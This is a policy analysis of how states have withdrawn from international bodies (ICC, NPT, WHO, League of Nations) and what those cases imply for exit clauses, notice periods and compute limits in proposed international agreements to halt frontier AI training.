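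Duterte's lawyers relied on Article 12, under which the Court may act on its prosecutor's initiative if the state concerned is a party to the treaty. The judges agreed that the state must normally still be a party when the Court uses its jurisdiction, and that a right to leave would mean little if the Court could open new cases forever. But they held that Article 127 protects matters already under consideration, and that a preliminary examination counts as one. The Court therefore kept its jurisdiction, because Bensouda had announced her preliminary examination before the Philippines gave notice of withdrawal.

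The defence replied that the year's notice was enough protection, since Bensouda could have requested an investigation in that time and had not explained why she didn't. It also pointed out that the French version of Article 127 uses *affaires*, which suggests a narrower meaning than "any matter". The judges answered that an examination may take more than a year, and that when the language versions differ, they should choose the meaning that best serves the treaty's aim of ending impunity. They said a state should not be able to escape by giving notice once it learns that prosecutors are looking at it. One of the five judges, Gocha Lordkipanidze, disagreed that a preliminary examination was enough.

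The judges said that their reading gave states a "clear timeline" for leaving, but the only clear deadline is that the prosecutor must open an examination before the exit takes effect. The examination then has no fixed end date. Duterte's lawyer, Nicholas Kaufman, complained that an investigation might now open "even twenty years down the line", GMA News reported. That is an extreme example, but the judgment does not rule it out. The ruling also gives a government that expects to be investigated a reason to leave before the prosecutor opens an examination.

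Ochoa (2026) argues in *A Not So Clean Break* that the ruling makes it harder for governments to influence prosecutors by threatening to leave. This is plausible where an examination is already open. Hungary's parliament cancelled the country's withdrawal a month after the ruling, but Ochoa does not link the two events.

### The arrest and the trial

The Court issued a secret warrant for Duterte on 7 March 2025. Philippine authorities arrested him days later, after he returned from Hong Kong, and he was in the Court's custody by 12 March. The judges confirmed all three charges of crimes against humanity on 23 April 2026, the day after his appeal failed, and later found him fit to stand trial, according to the ICC's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026).

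The trial opened on 30 November 2026. *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial* (2026) reports that Duterte, who is 81, pleaded not guilty to all the charges. One charge covers his time as mayor of Davao City, and the other two cover killings during his presidency. The charges list 84 murders and two attempted murders. Prosecutors describe these as a sample of a much larger number, and they plan to call 70 to 100 witnesses. CNA's *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte faces ICC murder trial* (2026) reports that lawyers represent more than 500 alleged victims in court and that the trial should run well into 2027.

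Duterte's arrest owed more to Philippine politics than to the wording of Article 127. Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who became president in 2022, had often disputed the Court's jurisdiction, and his government brought the 2023 appeal. By early 2025 he had fallen out with the Duterte family, including his vice president, Sara Duterte, the former president's daughter. The Rome Statute had not changed, but Marcos now had much less reason to protect his predecessor.

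The government's legal duty to make the arrest was also less certain than the ICC's right to hold the trial. Under Article 127, a former member must cooperate with investigations that began while it was a member, but the judges authorised the Philippine investigation in 2021, after the country had left. That same year, the Philippine Supreme Court said the country still had to accept the ICC's jurisdiction over alleged crimes from its years of membership. This gave Marcos some legal support at home, but he could probably have refused to make the arrest without serious consequences.

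Burundi had a clearer duty to cooperate, because the judges authorised an investigation there just before its exit took effect in October 2017. The investigation has not led to an arrest, and Ochoa describes murders, disappearances and torture continuing with almost complete impunity.

It also mattered that the accused was an individual, because Duterte's successor could hand him over without giving up territory, weapons or any of his own policies. A Japanese government that obeyed the League would have had to give up Manchuria and confront its own army.

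### What each body could do after the exit

After Japan left, the League could withhold recognition from Manchukuo, ask for reports on the Pacific islands and, from 1938, encourage its members to impose sanctions. None of this removed Japanese troops from China. The ICC could do much more after the Philippines left. It then opened an investigation, issued a warrant and began a trial, and it needed the Philippine government's help mainly for the arrest.

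But the ICC's surviving jurisdiction covers only crimes committed before the withdrawal took effect, so the court cannot use it to try anyone for a killing in the Philippines after 16 March 2019. Japan's worst conduct in China also came after it had left the League. Some proposals for an AI halt likewise contain duties that outlast membership. With a rule like Article 127, a halting body could finish investigating a training run from before a state left, and perhaps pursue the executives responsible if a later government handed them over. It would have no authority under that rule over training that began after the exit, even though a halt is meant to prevent new training.

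## What the cases share and where they differ

North Korea and the United States each moved to leave twice, so the five states give seven episodes to compare.

| Episode | What the body did | What the state did | Notice required and given | What each side lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea and the NPT, 1993–94 | The IAEA's Board demanded access to two undeclared sites, then found non-compliance | Gave notice, then suspended it | Three months; suspended with one day left | The IAEA lost evidence about past plutonium; North Korea lost most technical assistance | A monitored freeze, with no inspection of the two sites |
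| North Korea and the NPT, 2003 | The Board deplored the removal of inspectors and warned of a further finding | Declared that its exit took effect at once | Three months; one day | The IAEA lost its access; North Korea faced UN sanctions, but only after its 2006 test | Nuclear weapons, and a legal status that nobody has settled |
| United States and the WHO, 2020–21 | Declared the COVID-19 emergency later than Trump thought it should; made no finding against the United States | Gave notice, which the next president revoked | One year; revoked with 167 days left | The WHO lost money and American staff for some months; the United States lost little | Still a member |
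| United States and the WHO, 2025–26 | Made no finding against the United States | Gave notice and left | One year; served, with dues unpaid | The WHO lost its largest donor; the United States lost its part in flu surveillance | Complete according to Washington; the WHO's members have not ruled |
| Iran and the NPT, 2005–26 | The Board made two findings and two referrals | Threatened to leave and cut back inspections | Three months; no notice given | The IAEA lost track of enriched uranium; Iran came under UN sanctions | Still a party in late November 2026 |
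| Japan and the League, 1933–35 | The Assembly condemned the seizure of Manchuria | Gave notice and left | Two years; served, with troops still in Manchuria | The League lost a great power; Japan lost its Council seat | Japan kept Manchuria and its Pacific islands |
| Philippines and the ICC, 2018–19 | The prosecutor opened a preliminary examination | Gave notice and left | One year; served | The Court lost jurisdiction over later crimes; the Philippines lost its vote among the members | The former president is on trial |

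### Accused states and dissatisfied funders

In five of these episodes, the body was investigating the state's conduct or had already condemned it. In the two American episodes, a funder thought the WHO had been too soft on somebody else. This difference affects what a body can offer to persuade the state to stay. An accused state wants the questions to stop, and the body can agree only by dropping the matter or changing how it investigates, as Blix offered to do at the two North Korean sites. A dissatisfied funder wants the body to do its job differently. The body may be able to do so without giving up the job, but not if its members hold the powers it would need, as they did at the WHO.

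Withholding a formal verdict would not have kept North Korea or the Philippines in, because both gave notice of withdrawal before any verdict, in 1993 and 2018 respectively. Only Japan left in direct response to a verdict, while Iran stayed after two. Four states are too few to estimate how often verdicts lead to withdrawal, but these cases count against the idea that the risk is greatest when a verdict is issued. To avoid provoking North Korea or the Philippines, the bodies involved would have had to stop their inquiries.

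Much of the damage also came before any exit took effect, or without one. North Korea and Iran shut inspectors out, and the United States stopped paying the WHO, while still bound by their obligations. The length of the notice period therefore mattered less than what happened during it. The League's two-year notice period achieved nothing, but the United States stayed in the WHO in 2021 because an election fell within its one-year notice period.

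Restoring a country's membership has been easier than recovering what the body lost in the meantime. Biden needed only a letter to end the first American withdrawal, but even a new North Korean government could not recover the evidence that the country destroyed in 1994.

### The wider record since 1914

These episodes are well known because so much was at stake, so they are a poor guide to how often states leave. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) traced exits from 534 organisations since 1914, mainly through press reports. They found 488 exits, including cases in which the other members suspended a state. They counted 387 voluntary withdrawals by 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations, and see no rise in recent years.

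Treaties show a similar pattern. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, found only 572 between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 130 ratifications. The counts probably differ because of how each defined withdrawal. Schmidt included only cases in which one state left while others remained bound, and some of Helfer's withdrawals were by states replacing an old treaty with a newer one.

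States threaten to leave far more often than they go. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that, "by some calculations", states do not follow through on about 90 per cent of these threats. In two of their examples, both from 2018, Trump threatened to leave NATO and the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. He left neither, but in response NATO members sped up their plans to spend more on defence, and the postal union agreed to lower costs for the United States.

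The 90 per cent therefore mixes bluffs with threats that worked, so it does not mean that a state has a nine-in-ten chance of staying whatever officials do to it. The figure also looks high for regional organisations. *Between Crisis and Revival* (Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi, 2025) counted more than 120 threats to leave them since 1945, and more than 50 actual exits. Some of those exits may have come without a threat, so dividing exits by threats does not give the share of threats that were carried out.

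About half of the states that withdrew later returned to the same organisation. The United States has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and its third exit is due to take effect on 31 December 2026. It announced its first exit in 1983 and did not rejoin until 2003. By then UNESCO had cut its budget and changed how it hired staff, and the US government wanted international support for the Iraq war. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that exit on its own rarely produces deep reform.

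In their statistics, two kinds of state are more likely to leave. One is a state whose policies have drifted away from those of the other members, so that it keeps losing arguments inside the organisation. The other is a state in decline, which has reason to bargain hard before it gets weaker, while a rising state can wait. Populist and nationalist governments were not consistently more likely to withdraw. Japan in 1933 fits the first description very well, having just lost a vote by 42 to 1, but it fits the second badly because its hold on East Asia was growing.

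One exit does not usually set off others, but the departure of a powerful member can. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries had left by 2017. They may have been copying Britain, or they may have had the same complaint. Withdrawals have also clustered in times of upheaval, such as the late 1930s and the early Cold War.

The consequences of leaving seem modest on average. Schmidt compared how often other states ratified agreements with a country before and after it left a treaty. Its former treaty partners ratified 7.9 per cent fewer over the next seven years, and states outside the treaty did not react in the same way. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, a chapter of their book, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) found that investors lost some confidence in countries that withdrew, and that those countries were less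 likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The material losses, which they measured for economic organisations, were limited. Consequences of this size are unlikely to deter a government that believes its survival is at stake, and the United States does not need a temporary seat because it has a permanent one.

Organisations mostly survive too. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, found no general link between withdrawals and an organisation's collapse. A founding member's departure could hasten collapse, but an economically powerful member's departure seemed to help the organisation survive, often because the organisation reformed or the member came back. In the case that matters most here, the United States is both a founder of the WHO and its richest member, so the first finding suggests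 its departure could hasten the WHO's collapse, while the second suggests it could help the WHO survive.

### Whether stronger bodies lose more members

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states were no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement, and they say they tested this in several ways. This is somewhat reassuring for an AI halt, because a body that could order one would risk losing members from the start if states left bodies that had real power over them.

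*International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) reports a less comforting result from an earlier version of the same data, covering 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014. The paper measures authority by whether a majority of members could bind the rest, and by how much power the members had handed over to the organisation itself. The second measure runs from 0 to 6, with three points for an independent secretariat and one each for enforcement, dispute settlement and monitoring.

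Binding majority votes more than doubled the estimated chance that a member would leave in a given year, and moving from the bottom of the 0-to-6 scale to the top nearly quadrupled it. The data contain about 162,000 observations, each covering one state's membership of one organisation for one year, but only about one in 860 was a withdrawal. Even four times that average is less than half a per cent a year.

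The two teams disagree less than they first appear to. Enforcement accounts for only one of the six points on the scale, so Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's result could arise mainly because states dislike independent officials or losing votes, with penalties making little difference. The effect was also much stronger for democracies, and for the most autocratic states it was too weak to distinguish from zero. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild explain this difference by arguing that voters blame a government for decisions it had no power to block.

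Neither result shows what happens after an adverse finding. States may tolerate an organisation's power to punish until the organisation uses it on them. States that expect adverse findings may also decline to join strong organisations, which would make those organisations look better at keeping members than they are. A proper test would compare members that a body had ruled against with similar members that it had not.

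Some withdrawals do follow rulings or penalties. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes three Caribbean countries that pulled out of human rights treaties in the late 1990s, after international bodies interpreted those treaties in a way that effectively abolished the death penalty there. More recently, Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the Economic Community of West African States. Regional organisations had suspended them after military coups, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think they left partly to save face.

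The data also cover mostly low-stakes bodies. More than half of all international organisations deal with economic matters. *Insuring the weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans) mentions that in 2011 Ireland left the international wine organisation and Panama left the International Grains Council. Exits like these are weak evidence of how a government would treat a threat to its main weapons programme. The NPT is probably not counted, since von Borzyskowski and Vabulas include only organisations with a secretariat, and the treaty has none of its own.

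Perhaps the closest parallel to an AI halt among these cases is the International Whaling Commission's 1982 ban on commercial whaling. Canada left that year. Iceland left in 1992, set up a rival North Atlantic body with other whaling countries, and rejoined the Commission in 2002. Japan stayed until 2018, trying many times to negotiate a change. The Commission lost some of the members it most needed to restrain because of the ban, but the departures were spread over decades. Whaling was also a small industry, and losing it threatened no government's security.

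### The American order of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) divides them into 31 UN entities and 35 others. They include the UN's climate convention and its scientific panel on climate change, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*.

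Most of the 66 entries in the memorandum would not count as withdrawals. If they all did, they would equal about a sixth of the world total since 1914. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of those on the list, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Many of the rest are forums, funds and programmes. A few, including the United Nations University, which published their analysis, have no member states, so there is nothing to withdraw from. For the UN entities, the order means the government will stop taking part or stop paying, according to IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities*.

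Trump kept the United States in the bodies where it has most control, including the Security Council, where it has a veto, and the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. This fits the wider pattern of states leaving organisations where they keep losing, and suggests that a powerful state is less likely to leave a body whose decisions it can block. Such a body would also find it hard to rule against that state.

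Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas may be too confident that withdrawals are not increasing, because their count stops in 2022. Lee's *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Group of States against Corruption, a European monitoring body that only Russia and Belarus had left before. That month KLIF's *U.S. Pushes More Countries To Leave International Criminal Court* (2026) reported that five countries had announced plans to leave the ICC over the past year. ABC News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026) attributes this to growing American pressure. There was no such pressure in the seven episodes above, where each government acted on its own grievance. A state that dislikes a body can apparently weaken it from outside by pressing its members to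 leave.

### Why treaties let states leave

Founders of international bodies often include a right to leave, even though exits can hurt the body. Helfer explains in *Exiting Treaties* that governments cannot know how an agreement will turn out, so an easy way to leave works like insurance. It makes more states willing to join, and they may accept deeper duties than they would if they had no way out. The American reservation to the WHO's constitution is an example.

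The insurance can also weaken the agreement. If leaving is too easy, governments will leave, or threaten to, whenever a duty becomes inconvenient, and the other members will expect this and put less effort into complying themselves. But if leaving is too hard, some states will refuse to join, and others will join and then cheat. Helfer thinks negotiators cannot find the right balance with any precision. He sees the departures of Japan, Germany, Italy and others from the League as part of the reason the drafters of the UN Charter left out an exit clause.

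Koremenos and Nau studied a random sample of 142 treaties in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Sixty per cent had an exit clause, including nearly all of those on human rights but fewer than half of those on security. Most of these treaties were between two states, so the percentages may not apply to large agreements, where exit clauses seem to be more common. Helfer's chapter on flexibility summarises the study's results.

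They also found that notice periods tended to be longer where a treaty faced an enforcement problem, meaning that each party would gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. Arms limits are the standard example. A state that could leave overnight would benefit from its rivals' restraint before they had time to respond. A year's warning gives the rivals time to prepare, which makes leaving less attractive. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) applies the same reasoning to environmental treaties and adds that states are more willing to join when they don't have to fear that others will suddenly defect.

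A waiting period, during which nobody may leave, solves a different problem from a notice period. Koremenos and Nau found longer waiting periods where governments wanted to commit themselves, or their successors, to a policy they might later be tempted to drop. The Paris Agreement on climate change has both. Parties could not leave in the first three years, and after that they had to give a year's notice. Trump announced the American exit in June 2017, but it could not take effect until 4 November 2020, the day after he stood for re-election. Biden brought the country back in after 107 days outside the agreement.

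These findings show only what negotiators expect notice periods to do. The evidence from the seven episodes on whether the periods work is mixed.

Exit clauses may also influence a body even when no member leaves or threatens to. Daßler and colleagues model an organisation in which a majority can adopt policies that benefit itself at the expense of a weaker member. Suppose membership is worth 5 units to that member. If it is free to leave, it will do so once the majority's policies harm it by more than 5 units, so a majority that wants to keep it will keep the harm within that limit. In support of this idea, they found that exit clauses were more common in organisations that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that need everyone's agreement.

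The low exit figures look less reassuring in this light, because they could mean either that states rarely want to leave or that organisations rarely give them a reason to. A count of withdrawals cannot distinguish between the two, since it does not include cases that a body dropped to keep a member.

### A model of the decision to declare

Some restraint is sensible, because losing a member can do more harm than a ruling does good. A small model shows when it goes too far. Imagine a body that has grounds to rule against a member and must decide whether to declare it or stay silent. Four quantities matter:

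- *p* is the chance that the state stays and complies after the declaration.
- *B* is the gain if it does.
- *L* is the loss if it leaves.
- *V* is the harm of staying silent.

If the body declares, it can expect *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. If it stays silent, it gets −*V*. It should declare when the first is larger than the second, and rearranging gives the condition

*p* > (*L* − *V*) / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *B* = 10 and *L* = 30. If silence does no harm (*V* = 0), the threshold is 30/40, or 0.75, so the body should speak only if it is at least 75% sure that the state will stay and comply. If the harm from silence is 10 (*V* = 10), the threshold falls to 20/40, or 0.5. Once silence is as harmful as losing the member, the body should speak however small the chance of compliance.

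The arithmetic also shows that declaring can be right even when the expected result is a loss. If *p* is 0.6 and *V* is 10, the body can expect 6 from compliance and −12 from exit, for a total of −6. Silence would be worse, at −10. Officials who forget that the status quo is doing harm will hold back too often.

*L* and *V* are not always independent. An accused state that leaves usually keeps doing what the body objected to, so the harm of silence continues after the exit and also belongs in *L*. In the example, suppose an exit adds a loss of 30 to that continuing harm of 10. *L* is then 40, and the threshold becomes 30/50, or 0.6. The harm of silence still strengthens the case for declaring, but by less than in the first calculation.

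An exit matters to the extent that it would worsen the body's existing situation. An exit by Iran in September 2026 would probably have made little difference to the IAEA, since Iran was already refusing most inspections. By contrast, a break with China in January 2020 would have cut off what little information the WHO was getting about the outbreak. Treaty rules can also reduce the loss, as they did when the ICC kept jurisdiction over Duterte after the Philippines withdrew.

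### Why states exaggerate their readiness to leave

The body has to estimate *p*, and the state knows far more about it, so a state that wants silence has an obvious reason to make *p* look small. Suppose the true chance that the state will stay and comply is 0.7, and *B*, *L* and *V* are 10, 30 and 10. The body should declare, because it can expect −2 from declaring and −10 from silence. If ministers give angry speeches and lawmakers table a withdrawal bill, officials may lower their estimate to 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5. The body then says nothing, and its expected result is 8 units worse than if it had declared.

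A state can get the same result by exaggerating *L*. In June 1993, Washington already feared that other states would follow North Korea out, which helped North Korea's negotiators.

Officials know this and will discount threats to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that governments limit their threats because a country that threatens to leave too often without doing so stops being believed. The IAEA's Board may have stopped believing Iran's warnings by 2026. But heavy discounting is risky too, since a government that means to leave will sound much like one that is bluffing.

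Actions that require a state to sacrifice something are better evidence of whether it will leave than words are. Formal notice is only slightly better evidence than a speech, because a state can usually revoke it. Stopping payments is stronger evidence, and so is building a substitute for what the body provides, as the United States did when it negotiated its own health agreements with other governments during 2025. But these actions are evidence only about whether the state will leave. A state that stays may still not comply, and the model's *p* requires both staying and complying.

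### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a state either complies or leaves, but Iran did neither. Adding this third outcome can change the answer. Suppose *B* is still 10, *L* 30 and *V* 10, and a state that stays but refuses to comply does as much harm as silence would, so refusal counts as −10. If the chance of compliance is 0.3, of refusal 0.6 and of exit 0.1, declaring yields 3 − 6 − 3 = −6, which is again better than the −10 from silence. Under the simple rule, the body would have stayed silent, because 0.3 is below 0.5. Where refusal is much more likely than exit, as it has been with Iran, the simple rule makes a body too reluctant to declare.

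The calculation also omits the body's reputation with its other members. If a threat to leave silences the body once, more states will try it. If discouraging them adds 5 units to the value of declaring, whether or not the accused state leaves, the original threshold of 0.5 drops to 15/40, or 0.375. But a powerful state that leaves may lead others to leave too, as Britain perhaps did at the Industrial Development Organization, and that would make *L* larger.

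Another assumption in the model is that only the accused state might leave. A member that finds the body too lenient, as the United States found the WHO, may also leave, so silence risks an exit too, and that risk belongs in *V*. Suppose a dissatisfied member has a one-in-five chance of leaving if the body says nothing, and the harm from losing it would also be 30. That raises the harm of silence by 6, from 10 to 16, and lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 14/40, or 0.35.

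Nobody could have reliably estimated that risk in January 2020. When Tedros waited eight days to declare an emergency, the American president had not yet begun to criticise the WHO in public. If a body can see a threat of exit, it usually comes from the state the body is about to name, while a member that would leave over the body's silence may not say so until later.

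## Exit terms in proposals for an AI halt

As of December 2026, no international body can order an AI halt. The United States and China, where most frontier AI is developed, have only begun to discuss limits. Trump and Xi talked about guardrails for AI earlier in the year but signed nothing, as Stan reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Their governments held a first AI dialogue in September while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). They then agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

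Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but neither government has published a text. The leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how. Exit terms for an AI halt therefore exist only in researchers' proposals, which no government has adopted.

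### A council of two

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains fifteen draft articles with notes on each. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely, which Scher and colleagues think may take decades.

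The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Developers had passed that limit by 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about three times as much to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval. Under Article IV, a new Coalition Technical Body would monitor them and could pause one run, or a class of runs, if it saw worrying capabilities.

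An Executive Council sits above the technical body and at first has only two members, the United States and China. Under Article III, all its "proactive" decisions need consensus, and each member can veto what the technical body decides. Article XI makes the council the judge of whether a state has violated the agreement, and no rule stops an accused member from voting. Either country could therefore block an adverse finding against itself, though Scher and colleagues don't say so. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that the consensus rule covers all the council's decisions, including findings, since it describes the council as working by "unanimous consensus". However, the draft never defines "proactive", and a finding could be read as a reaction instead. Short-notice inspections of suspected sites also need consensus, so either country could refuse one on its own territory.

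Taking away the accused member's vote would not solve this in a council of two, because only the accuser would be left to judge the case. The League of Nations could leave out Japan's vote in 1933 because it had dozens of other members.

Because each country could veto a ruling, either could avoid one without threatening to leave. But the veto creates a risk that when one country blocks a finding, the other will leave because it considers the agreement too lenient, as the United States left the WHO. The council's members pay the whole regular budget, so if the two split it evenly, the technical body would lose half its income when either left, a much larger share than the United States paid of the WHO's dues.

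The ban on training above 10^24 FLOP applies without any declaration, so the veto does not make prohibited training lawful. Inspectors from both countries must also approve each monitored run in writing before it starts. Either country can therefore block a monitored run anywhere in the world. Once a run is under way, either can also veto an order to pause it.

### The pause order in the earlier draft

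*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version written to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains almost the same pause order but assigns it to a different body. Its council has 15 members, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Most decisions need only a majority, and no member has a veto. If every member voted, eight could find against the United States or China.

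The earlier version was weaker in other respects. If the agency neither responded to a report of a planned run in the monitored range within 30 days nor asked for more time, the run counted as approved. Under the later draft, a run cannot start if the agency does not respond.

The change of council was deliberate. Scher and colleagues argue that no AI agreement can work without both countries, and that a body with few decision-makers can adapt faster. Research on exits gives them some support. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found that members were more likely to leave organisations in which a majority could bind them. A leading AI power might leave if the 15-member council ruled against it. Such an exit is less likely with the two-member council, because it could hardly make that ruling.

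Smaller states have less say over amendments under the later draft. The earlier draft normally required every party to accept an amendment. Under the later draft, an amendment takes effect once the United States and China agree on it, even if it changes the exit terms. Congress had a similar worry about the WHO in the 1940s, and a middle-sized country would have more reason to worry here.

### What a leaver would have to give up

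Article XV of the MIRI draft copies the extraordinary-events clause found in the NPT and other arms control treaties, but it requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, while the NPT requires three. The clause is looser in one way. A withdrawing party has to notify only the technical body and does not have to describe the events, so other governments would have no written grounds to challenge.

A departing state must do much more than the NPT requires. During the notice year, it must help the other parties ensure that it cannot train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either send its chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips abroad, under control that the council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. The rule covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A state that left over a single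 paused training run would therefore also lose the data centres that run its existing AI services. Scher and colleagues say they did not readily find measures like these in earlier treaties.

The draft does not settle whether giving up the chips is a condition of leaving or only a duty during the notice year. The American exit from the WHO remains in dispute because of the same ambiguity about paying outstanding dues. A state could reach the end of the year with its data centres intact and declare that it had left. If the United States or China were leaving, it would keep its council seat during that year and could veto any destination its rival proposed for the chips. Disabling the chips would then be the only way to comply.

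Article XII is meant to deal with a state that keeps its chips. If there is credible evidence that anyone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the draft's limits, a party may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The party should normally try sanctions and similar measures first, but it does not need permission to act, because the council reviews the action only afterwards. Under Article XV, a party that leaves remains exposed to these actions.

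The arrangement is dangerous because a state that has left is no longer bound by the parties' promise not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions, and could treat a strike as an act of war. If the United States or China carried out the strike, that country could also block a finding that it had gone too far. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but those attacks left inspectors unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium. A strike might similarly destroy some of the departing state's chips and leave nobody able to locate the rest.

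### Finke's four months

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from more pessimistic assumptions: the NATO countries and China have signed, some countries outside the agreement still have a modest ability to develop frontier AI, no party can switch off another's chips, and states comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke proposes a five-year cap on training compute, during which a new organisation would suggest conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could leave earlier over extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

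Finke bases the four-month notice period on how quickly a data centre can be built. Finke imagines an outside country that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The parties need to be free to respond before that country overtakes them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The fastest plan for one that draws a gigawatt of power would take 12 months, but Finke uses the shorter figure.

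A party could therefore safely wait at most four months if an outsider were building at record speed. The notice period in the MIRI draft is meant to give the remaining parties time to prepare for a member's departure. No single length can do that well and also let a party respond quickly to an outsider. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China broke out of an agreement and the United States then obeyed a 12-month notice period, the United States could lose that lead before it was free to respond. But a rule that let the United States leave in four months would let China do so too.

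Reliable monitoring would ease this conflict, as Finke partly recognises. If the parties could predict or prevent the growth of computing capacity elsewhere, an outsider could not surprise them and they could safely wait longer. The MIRI draft relies on controlling the chip supply for this purpose, which makes its longer notice period easier to defend.

Finke's appendix gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but the treaty requires three. Finke's proposed four months is therefore longer than the NPT's notice period. The mistake doesn't affect the recommendation, since Finke did not derive it from the NPT. Among 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied, four months is at the 28th percentile, so it is short but not extreme.

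Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Finke bases this on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships and bound its parties for about 14 years, and on disputed exits from later treaties. The naval treaty did eventually allow exit on two years' notice, and Japan's notice ended it for every party.

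States could still try to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, as they have with the WHO and other bodies. Finke also thinks that an outsider catching up could count as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which can justify leaving a treaty. That argument would be harder if the parties had discussed the danger while negotiating, because the change must be one they did not foresee.

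A government that dislikes the agreement can also leave by refusing to extend it when the five-year term ends, without giving notice or claiming an extraordinary event. Threats to leave would carry more weight in the fifth year than in the first. Finke notes that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the last months preparing to expand.

### Notice on the day of the halt

Suppose a state gives notice of withdrawal on the same day that a halting body declares a halt. How soon the state could finish a large training run depends on how many chips it has. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 H100s would get there in just under three hours. A run a thousand times larger, at 10^27 FLOP, would take them about 117 days. Real clusters lose some efficiency as they grow,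 so these runs would take somewhat longer in practice.

The table shows the earliest day the state could finish the larger run, assuming that it uses 100,000 H100s in each case and that any construction begins on day 0. A gigawatt site could hold far more H100s. In the first three rows, inspections continue and the state obeys the limit until its exit takes effect. In the last row, it shuts the inspectors out and starts training as soon as it can.

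| Notice period | Data centre already running | New site built in 4 months | New site built in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, inspections continue | Day 208 | Day 239 | Day 482 |
| 4 months, inspections continue | Day 239 | Day 239 | Day 482 |
| 12 months, inspections continue | Day 482 | Day 482 | Day 482 |
| Any length, inspections refused | Day 117 | Day 239 | Day 482 |

While inspections continue, a long notice period mainly delays states that already have large data centres. Extending the period from three months to twelve delays such a state by another 274 days. A state that needs a year to build a data centre would not be ready any sooner with a shorter notice period, because it can build during that time. This assumes that the agreement limits only training, as Finke's does. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body must approve transfers of AI chips, so it could block chips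 for a new data centre.

Progress in algorithms would shorten the delay. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a state that waited 12 months could match the 117-day run in 39 days and finish on day 404. A cap on compute alone would not prevent this, but the MIRI draft tries to by restricting research as well as training.

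A state that fully complied with Article XV would not appear in the table, because it would have given up its clusters by day 365. It would then have to rebuild them without buying chips from any party. A government that wants to train a forbidden model therefore has no reason to follow Article XV when it leaves.

If the state refuses inspections, the length of the notice period affects how much of the run is a breach, but not when the run ends. With three months' notice, the state would be in breach for the first 91 of the 117 days, and with four or twelve months it would be in breach throughout. North Korea kept inspectors from the sites that mattered during its notice period in 1993, so a halting body should expect such refusals. The draft's dispute procedure is fast by diplomatic standards, but it would also be too slow. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five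 days to explain itself, while the 100,000 chips could pass the limit before noon on the first day.

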